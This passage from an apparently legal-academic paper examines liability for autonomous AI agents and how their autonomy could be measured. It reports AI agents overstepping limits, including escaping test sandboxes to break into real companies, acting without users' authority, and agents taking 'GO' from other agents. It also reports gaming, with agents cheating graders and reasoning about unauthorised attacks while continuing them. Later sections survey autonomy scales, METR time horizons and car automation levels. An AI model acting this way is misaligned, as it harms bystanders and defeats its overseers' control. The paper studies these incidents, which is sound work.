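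OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest in April, during tests run with a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left a connection open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model released malicious software that 15 real computers ran within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, a model that could not reach its assigned target broke into an unrelated company's application. By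 the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Meta's case became public in August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the episode to Fortune (2026) and promised a full account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta had told the model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google had confirmed three break-ins in May by its Gemini model, again in tests that Irregular was running. Google confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal published the story, although Irregular says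 it notified the laboratories in late July.

All four developers were running their own models, so the firm that built the agent had also deployed it and set its task. A victim therefore has an obvious defendant, and Irregular is a possible second one in the cases that involved it. The difficult question of how to split a loss between a user and a developer hardly arises, so these incidents are more useful as evidence of how agents behave than as models of future disputes.

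Public authorities have responded mostly by gathering evidence. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. California's did the same in October, as part of what Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as a broader investigation of the risks from OpenAI's models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported a November subpoena from Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

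The European Commission has asked about the Hugging Face breach and is also looking into an episode in May in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers tests of this type. A fine would not compensate the companies that the agents broke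 into.

### Agents working for ordinary users

The cases outside the laboratory are smaller and rest on weaker evidence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes one reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. While he slept, the agent approached people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

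Yao also describes a February 2026 dispute in open-source software, where volunteer maintainers decide which changes go into a shared program. One maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator reportedly let it find bugs, submit fixes, respond to activity on the site and write a blog, gave it minimal instructions, and did not read the post before it was published. The account of the operator's role is second-hand, and no court has found the post defamatory.

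The Australian gym booking, in which an agent allegedly removed another customer from a full fitness class, resembles these two cases. In each, a private person gave an agent a fairly vague goal, and the agent took a step that the person says, or presumably would say, was never part of it. Heyneman's agent mainly cost Heyneman money, though the organisers also lost a sponsorship they thought they had. The other two agents allegedly harmed strangers, who had no contract with anyone involved and no chance to set limits on the agent.

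### Who chose the means

People who use an agent deliberately let it choose the means, because that is what makes it useful. Anthropic's testers did not tell the model how to find the hidden information or limit where it could look. Heyneman did not choose the people his agent wrote to. The assumption that the user picks the means is therefore false for practically any agent given a goal instead of a list of steps, including the many that never harm anyone.

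The fact that an agent chose its own means may not matter much legally. An employer who sends a buyer to a trade fair does not choose the stalls either, but still pays for what the buyer orders. It matters more whether the agent used means that the user had ruled out, or would obviously have ruled out if asked. The agent that criticized the maintainer had permission to publish, so its operator may find it hard to say that it exceeded its instructions. Heyneman's agent had permission to seek access to the event but, on his account, not to spend $31,000. OpenAI's agents went furthest, because they got past a technical barrier meant to keep them off the internet.

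The logs from that incident show agents questioning their own orders in writing, which a hammer or fax machine cannot do, though nobody knows what, if anything, lies behind the text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", after which the agents continued it. Other agents in the same incident wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. In Anthropic's first incident, the model's reasoning in all four runs eventually identified the target as a real company, but none of the runs stopped for that reason. In two of them, the model concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

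A record like this can help either side in court. It supports a user's claim that the agent knew, in whatever sense software can know, that it was acting outside its instructions. But it also gives the people in charge a warning they can act on, which an ordinary tool like a hammer does not. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning and had not applied it to these tests. It found afterwards that the system would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer that leaves such a system switched off will have trouble arguing that it could do nothing because the agent chose the steps.

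### What people could have predicted

Nobody at OpenAI predicted that a software test would end on Hugging Face's servers, but the company's position is weaker under the British legal statement, where the question is whether harm "of the kind" was foreseeable. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages in a shared software service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same messages, according to Axios, and staff decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity that finally ended the tests on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. The company concedes that it should have responded faster to the early signs.

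OpenAI's review also found that the behaviour clustered in identifiable conditions. No OpenAI model had ever correctly solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents that caused most of the trouble were also the ones that OpenAI allowed to reason longest. In training, the research model had become more likely to probe its surroundings, and some of those attempts had earned it a reward. Trouble was much more likely when an agent had an impossible task, a lot of time to reason, a training history that rewarded shortcuts and no safeguards. OpenAI knew or could have found out each of these facts in advance, and they could have shown which runs were riskier, though not exactly which would go wrong.

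Specific acts remain very hard to predict, and are sometimes hard to make sense of afterwards. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They carried on for days because they had read about the test online and inferred that the grader would also check how they had solved each task. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

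Models from the same developer also behaved differently when they met evidence that a target was real. The oldest of Anthropic's three models kept attacking. Mythos 5 wrote early on that releasing the malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. Anthropic's newest model stopped, and so did Google's. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that more advanced models respond better, but notes that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. A deployer could not safely predict how the next version will behave from one version's good conduct.

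How foreseeable a harm is also depends on who had to foresee it. OpenAI had logs, alerts and a security team, while the Australian gym customer had an app. Before the summer of 2026, it would have seemed far-fetched to someone in his position that a request for a class might end in a break-in. Since then, developers have been much less able than customers to claim surprise. Businesses that deploy agents fall somewhere in between, because they can read the news reports but rarely the model's training records.

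### Who started it

In every one of these cases, a person started the agent and gave it a task. Anthropic saw no evidence in any of its runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models did the tasks they were given in the tests, mostly on the false premise that the companies they were attacking were fictional. This is the best evidence for the old view that software does not act on its own initiative, and it is hard to dismiss, though it comes from the firm with the most to gain from it.

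The maintainer's case fits that view less well. Yao describes personal agents such as OpenClaw, which start up on a schedule, keep a memory between sessions and send messages on their user's behalf. The human command behind such an agent's action may be days or weeks old. The maintainer's rejection of some code set off the alleged attack, and nobody asked for an article about it. The tool label can still be stretched to cover this, since a spring gun also fires long after its owner has gone home, in response to something the victim does, and the owner is still responsible. But a spring gun has one possible response, which its owner selected, whereas the coding agent could have revised its code, moved on to another project or done nothing.

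OpenAI's incident raises a different difficulty, because some of the agents took instructions from each other. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. By July the agents were dividing up the work, and some had stopped pursuing their own test question and were gaining access and collecting information that might help the group. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation, so the immediate command for that step came from a program. OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

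So the assumption still holds for an agent that does one job and stops. For agents that run indefinitely on a standing instruction or exchange messages with other agents, it holds only in the sense that someone started them. A court could accept all of this evidence and still keep the tool label, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does for contracts. The court would then be using the label as a rule about who pays, because the label would no longer accurately describe what the software does.

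### Autonomy or unreliability?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and reply that a toaster that catches fire also does something its owner did not choose, predict or start. On this view, the incidents show that agents are unreliable, and product liability already provides a remedy for unreliable tools. The objection is partly right, because autonomy depends on how closely people supervise an agent, whatever the result. Heyneman's agent would have been just as autonomous if it had got him a free speaking slot, so its failure is not evidence of autonomy.

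Very unreliable software can also have little autonomy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, another of Yao's examples, lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss used ChatGPT, which invented court decisions. They cited the decisions in a brief and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. The lawyers decided what to do with every word ChatGPT produced, so it had almost no autonomy. The court did not need a theory of AI agents to find that the lawyers had abandoned their duty to check.

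Unlike a faulty toaster, which fails to make toast, OpenAI's agents caused harm in the break-ins because they were persistent and skilled at solving a problem, and the harm grew with their effort. One can call this a defect, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar shortcuts, and a lawyer for Hugging Face probably would. But the defect lies in how the system selects its steps, which matters only where someone has let it select them. Anthropic classifies its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. That reading clearly serves its interests, but the facts mostly support it, because people left the connection open and told the models it was closed. Anthropic still accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

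Separately, autonomy removes the person who might have caught the mistake. The lawyers in *Mata* could have checked the citations, but Heyneman was asleep, and the coding agent's operator did not read the post. An error-prone system under close supervision can cause the same loss as a fairly reliable one that nobody watches. A court would want to know which it was dealing with, because the careless party is likely to be different.

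### How often agents exceed their instructions

Anthropic's review provides the most useful figure because it also gives the total number of runs. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model got into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. The figure covers only break-ins, so it leaves out runs in which a model went beyond its instructions without getting into anyone's systems. Four of the six runs came from a single badly designed exercise, in which the fictional company shared a name with a real one, so the rate partly reflects how often testers make that mistake. Anthropic also ran the tests that it was reviewing.

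A company's count of its own models' break-ins can easily be too low. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all the transcripts. Until outsiders have checked such a count, a court would do better to treat it as a minimum.

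Other tests confirm that the behaviour recurs. In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions in its tests. In one case an agent tried to trick a human into running malicious code. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). A list of incidents can show that something is possible, and several lists make it hard to call a freak event, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing happened.

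The laboratory figures probably overstate the danger from the agents that businesses buy. Developers ran the hacking tests without the safeguards they put on released products, and Anthropic maintains that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI tested how prone a model is to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This matters for liability because it makes the developer's and deployer's choice of set-up one of the biggest known influences on whether an agent misbehaves. The same model can pose a very different risk if a deployer removes the safeguards.

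No comparable figure exists for agents in ordinary use. The Davos, maintainer and gym cases became known because someone complained or a journalist took an interest, and nobody knows how many agents did what their users wanted over the same months, or did something else that went unreported. A court can reasonably treat it as established that agents choose their own means, and that a developer should expect some of them to get round restrictions when a task is very hard and safeguards are off. The evidence is not yet enough to estimate how likely an accounting firm's agent is to delete a client's files in a normal week, so a defendant who claims that the risk was negligible, or a claimant who says it was obvious, will have to prove it from that agent's own record.

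## Can an agent's autonomy be measured well enough for a court?

If liability is to vary with autonomy, a court needs a way to tell degrees of autonomy apart. Researchers have created ordered scales, usually with five levels, and collected measurements such as how long an agent works before a person steps in. Most of this work is meant for engineers, managers and policymakers, although Soder and colleagues designed a five-level scale with liability in mind. The results can conflict, partly because some methods measure what an agent could do and others measure how closely people supervise it.

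### Scales based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". It names five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with one imagined agent. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and is asked to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

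At level 1 the user is an operator, who decides what to look up and in what order, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work itself, asking for the user's preferences and expert knowledge as it goes. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent consults them only about steps with serious consequences. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch and, in an emergency, shut the agent down.

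Sebastian Heyneman's agent, which committed him to a 24,000-franc conference sponsorship while he slept, was in practice working at level 5. A properly built level 4 agent would have asked him before committing the money. The developer could have made that change by having the software stop before any payment, without changing the model. This is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Even a mediocre agent can work unattended on simple, well-defined jobs.

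They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency and is nearly harmless, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody looking at it. A level of autonomy is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the court also knows what the agent had access to.

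The scale needs at least one change for legal use, because a court would have to count only human users. Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a user if it makes the request, which suits engineers who build systems out of many agents. But during the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents paused and then carried on because another agent had posted "GO". An agent that waits for another program's permission could be rated level 4 although no person approved anything.

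Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. A certificate would describe how an agent behaves, so that other developers and agents could judge the risk of working with it. A court could also use the certificate as evidence, since it would come from an outsider and predate the dispute. But it would cover the product only as the developer designed it. If a user switched off the approval prompts after certification, the certificate would no longer describe the agent accurately.

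### Capability and permission

Many scales mix what a system can do with what its owner allows it to do, partly because their designers borrowed from the levels of car automation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents two separate scales. Most of the team works for ExxonMobil's technology and engineering company. The paper starts from the fact that an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval.

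| Level | Permission (A): what people do | Capability (C): what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": do the task and call the agent for single steps | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called |
| 2 | "Instructions on": ask for advice, then act on it themselves | Reason well enough to help with decisions, such as forecasts |
| 3 | "Eyes on": supervise a series of steps that the agent carries out | Plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define |
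| 4 | "Mind on": set the goal and limits, without approving steps | Work out and complete open-ended tasks from a goal, as advanced coding agents do |
| 5 | "Mind off": set policies before the agent starts | Run a whole operation, such as a supply chain, and adapt it |

Reviewers in this scheme start with the agent's capability, which limits the permission it can be given, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. They then consider how much damage the agent could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable for it, and they lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to end up between A1 and A3, even where the agents are capable of more.

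Level A3 would cause trouble in court because it covers two quite different arrangements. An agent qualifies if a person approves its actions, or if it acts without approval and someone can reverse or mitigate the result. Zheng and colleagues regard a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled program as reversible, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. This grouping is sensible for managing risk, but a judge could not tell from an A3 rating whether a human approved the step that caused the harm.

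One scale measures how autonomously an agent can act and the other how autonomously it is allowed to act, like a car's top speed and the speed limit. After an accident, a court mostly wants to know how autonomously the agent was acting at the time, just as it would want to know how fast the car was travelling. The permission level still has some value as evidence, because a company that authorised an agent at A3 and then left it to run unsupervised has broken its own rule.

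### The time horizon

A lawyer looking for a measure of an agent's autonomy would probably find the time horizon first. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to express the ability of AI systems in human terms. The paper came from METR, the independent evaluator that Anthropic approached about reviewing its transcripts. METR has published figures for successive models, and *The New York Times* has called it "the world's informal A.I. umpire".

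Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates the time a task takes a person. The set they re-examined has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Skilled professionals make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give an estimate of two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR lacked enough valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

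The AI agents then try the same tasks without human help, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β shows how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) equals α/β. For 80 percent success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon. If β were 0.6, for example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 24 minutes. The choice of success rate therefore matters a great deal, and the method doesn't determine which rate a court should use.

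The 50 percent is an average across tasks, some of which a model may always complete and others always fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

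Recent horizons are much longer and less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model had nearly exhausted the test, which contained few very long tasks, and that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and shows that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes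 a person about a week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. In a March research note, METR (2026) said this choice often affects estimates by a factor of two in both directions. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, to roughly three and a half hours, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although the models had not changed. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set had measured human times.

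The human times add further error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend across many models is therefore much more reliable than the figure for any one of them. This helps forecasters more than it helps a court, which has to judge a single agent.

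Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the relation between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI, and found that it was almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A legal threshold in that flat range would separate agents of nearly equal ability.

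The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve messy instructions and other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolated METR-style horizons at 80 percent success were 33 times the figure OpenAI released for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they combine several estimates, but with a gap that size, two honest experts could give a jury very different numbers for the same model.

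Even a perfect time horizon would measure an agent's capability, not its autonomy. METR says the term does not mean how long agents can act autonomously. It expresses a task's difficulty as the hours a person would need, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. METR also runs every model without human help, so its test cannot distinguish an agent that a deployer supervises closely from the same agent running alone.

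### Records of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to what a court would want, because it covers agents working for real users. It draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. It also uses data from Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. There Anthropic could see only separate tool calls, each a single use of an outside function such as running a command or sending an email.

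Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, measuring from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

The rise was smooth, even when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. This supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy and capability can change separately. METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that this is not directly comparable with its own figure, because METR's measures task difficulty in human hours and Anthropic's measures elapsed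 time, but still concludes that people allow models less freedom than the models could handle.

Turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic admits. Turns get shorter when a faster model does the same work or when an agent divides a job among several helpers, even though people are no more involved.

Approvals and interruptions show more about supervision. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of them, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions, so their greater use of auto-approval doesn't necessarily mean they supervise less. Anthropic attributes this pattern to beginners checking each step in advance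 and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. An agent's freedom in a given session therefore depends on the model's tendency to ask, the user's habits and the design of the product. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a feature of a deployment, and that testing a model before release cannot fully establish it.

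On Anthropic's API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, so people were less often involved where they might have been more useful. Claude made these judgements on a sample of nearly a million calls. When Anthropic's staff checked by hand, Claude was almost always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent is an upper bound.

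The study has other limits. It covers one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards, and it could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The main limit is that the figures are averages over many users. Knowing that a person was involved in 73 percent of calls does not establish whether anybody approved the particular command that wiped a client's database.

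### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose assessing an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, without running the agent. This code connects a model to its tools, passes results between them and determines when the agent stops or asks a person. An assessor scores the code for impact (what the agent's actions can affect) and oversight (how far people can monitor and control the agent). The researchers demonstrated the approach on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications that use it.

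Inspection is cheap, and it is safe because the agent has no chance to do damage. It also suits litigation, because an expert can point to the line that asks for approval before a payment, or to the place where that line should be, and the other side's expert can read the same file.

But the code contains only the product's design, which is one of the three things that determine autonomy in Anthropic's account. The model's tendency to stop and ask comes from its training, and the user's decision to approve everything in advance may be recorded in a settings file or made with a click that leaves no trace in the program. Someone who had read only the design of OpenAI's test machines would have scored the agents as confined, but the agents got out.

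### One coding agent, several scores

Suppose a payroll company uses a coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, to clean up a database. The agent plans its own work, and the developer ships it with a rule that it must get approval before running any command that changes data. One evening an engineer starts the job and approves 40 commands one by one. She tires of the prompts, turns on full auto-approval and goes home. The agent runs for another 31 minutes and issues 60 more commands, the last of which deletes a client's only pay records. The company's written policy allows the agent to work under supervision.

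| Method | What the assessor looks at | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' levels | The product as shipped | Level 4, user as approver |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | The settings when the records disappeared | Level 5, user as observer |
| Zheng and colleagues' permission scale | The company's policy | A3, "eyes on" |
| Zheng and colleagues' capability scale | What the agent can do | C4 |
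| METR's time horizon | The model's results on METR's tasks | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Turn length | The last stretch of the session | 31 minutes |
| Human involvement | All 100 commands | 40 percent |
| Code inspection | The approval rule and the switch that disables it | Moderate autonomy |

None of these scores is a mistake. The payroll company's lawyer can truthfully say that the company authorised only supervised work and that a person approved 40 percent of the commands. The client's lawyer can truthfully reply that nobody was there when the agent caused the harm. If the client also sues the developer, the developer will emphasise the approval rule in its code.

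The 31 minutes mean little without a comparison to other turns, and that comparison changes quickly. In late September 2025, a turn that long would have been among the longest 0.1% in Claude Code, but by early January it would not have been. A rule that defined high autonomy by that percentile would therefore have classified the same behavior differently within four months.

An automatic classifier could also misjudge the deletion. If its input included the whole conversation, the engineer's 40 approvals shortly before the deletion might well lead it to record a human in the loop. Claude tended to err in that direction in Anthropic's study. Only the settings and the times of her last approvals show that she had stopped supervising.

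### Four tests for a legal measure

Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, an American federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence may ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use and whether the relevant experts accept it. A measure of autonomy would have to meet similar demands. It must measure autonomy and not something related to it (validity), and a second assessor must get the same result (repeatability). It must also describe the agent as it was when the harm occurred, and it should not depend on the defendant's word.

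The time horizon is not a valid measure of autonomy, because it measures capability, but it can still be evidence of foreseeability. A developer whose model can finish a week of skilled work unaided will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a long series of unsupervised steps. The same is true of the C scale. The A scale comes closer because it measures permission, but an agent can exceed its permission, or a user can quietly widen it, as in the payroll case. Feng and colleagues' levels do measure autonomy if the assessor counts only human users and looks at the settings in force rather than the design. The share of steps that a person approved also measures it, provided that somebody read the steps first.

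The scales are weakest on repeatability. An agent that plans its own work, asks about preferences and also needs approval for payments has features of both level 3 and level 4, and careful assessors could disagree. Zheng and colleagues rightly make consistent judgements by different reviewers one of their design aims. This could be checked by having several assessors rate the same agents and counting how often they agree, and a court should want to see that result before it relies on a level. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard repository of methods for evaluating the characteristics of agents, and they treat autonomy as only one of five. An expert would have little to cite to show that the field accepts a particular scale.

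A numerical measure of autonomy is not necessarily precise. If a statute imposed a stricter duty above a time horizon of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed the threshold on the best estimate, but its confidence interval extends well below eight hours. In Anthropic's study, Claude scored tool calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic says these scores are useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. Timing a session is more dependable, though definitions vary. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* ends a turn only when a person gives input, whereas Anthropic ends it when Claude stops working. For an agent that stops and restarts itself on a schedule, the two definitions could produce very different lengths from the same record.

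Almost no published figure meets the requirement that it apply to the moment of harm. METR tests a model with software that METR chooses, while the agent that caused the harm ran inside the defendant's product with the defendant's permissions. METR may never have tested the model. In the summer of 2026, its list still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Certificates, company policies and code inspections all describe the agent at some earlier time or in general. A code inspection can come close to meeting the requirement if the expert also obtains the exact version and settings in use on the day.

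METR does well on independence, as would a certifying body that did not rely too heavily on fees from the developers it certified. Anthropic studied its own products and used its own model as the judge. A company that uses the permission scale assigns its own level and may later be the defendant. A party that knows which number the court will look at also has a reason to aim for it.

No published measure passes all four tests. The best evidence of autonomy is a simple session log that shows each step, the permissions in force, whether a person or a program approved the step, and when a person last gave any input. In the payroll case, such a log would show that the engineer approved the first 40 commands and none of the last 60, and that she gave no input for the final 31 minutes. The log passes the tests of validity and the moment of harm because of what it records. It should also pass the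 test of repeatability, because two experts would count the same approvals.

Independent measurement is difficult because the defendant usually holds the log. Jellyfish Research combined usage data that Claude Code can export with records from the code-sharing site GitHub, so an outsider can calculate turn length and human involvement without relying on the developer's analysis. Other parties may hold records of the same events, including the cloud company that hosts the database and the victim. A court can compare these with the defendant's log, as it compares a driver's account with traffic camera footage. If the defendant kept no log or withholds it, the EU directive's presumption of a defect and the British Taskforce's suggestion about missing records would help some claimants.

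Which firm has the log also matters. Anthropic can reconstruct whole Claude Code sessions, and later analysed about 400,000 of them from October 2025 to April 2026. It cannot reliably do this for agents that other companies build on its API, because it cannot tell which requests belong together. For those agents, only the firm that built or runs the software is likely to have the full sequence. If a rule required the model's developer to prove how autonomous such an agent was, the developer might be unable to comply.

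A log of this kind supports fairly coarse distinctions. It can show whether a person approved the harmful step, and often whether anyone could have stopped it. It will seldom show whether an agent belonged at level 3 or level 4, so a legal rule that made large sums depend on that boundary would lead to disputes between expert witnesses in every case. The evidence available now could support a rule with two or three broad categories, if the categories depended on facts in the log.

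Approval is also weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. The engineer may have read all 40 commands or clicked through them in two minutes, and a log of the clicks alone would look the same either way. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against laws that require a person to approve every action because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product that such laws would slow down, but its data on interruptions suggest that some users who approve everything in advance are still watching. A court would learn more from a log that also recorded how long each prompt stayed on the screen, what the engineer could see of the agent's work and whether she had ever stopped it.

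## What happened when car law tied liability to levels of automation?

Car legislation has gone furthest in making liability depend on whether a person or a machine was in control when the harm happened. Germany changed its road traffic law for this purpose in 2017 and 2021, and Britain passed statutes in 2018 and 2024. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, so in 2025 a Florida jury had to decide how far a car's level of automation protected its manufacturer.

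### The six levels

The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. They sort driving features by how a person and a system divide the work.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
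|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System, within set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1, and adding a system that keeps the car in its lane makes it Level 2. A Level 3 feature might drive through a motorway traffic jam while the person behind the wheel reads email. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces the wording for Level 4, at which the system does all the driving "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately". A level describes a feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 3 on the motorway and Level 0 after leaving it.

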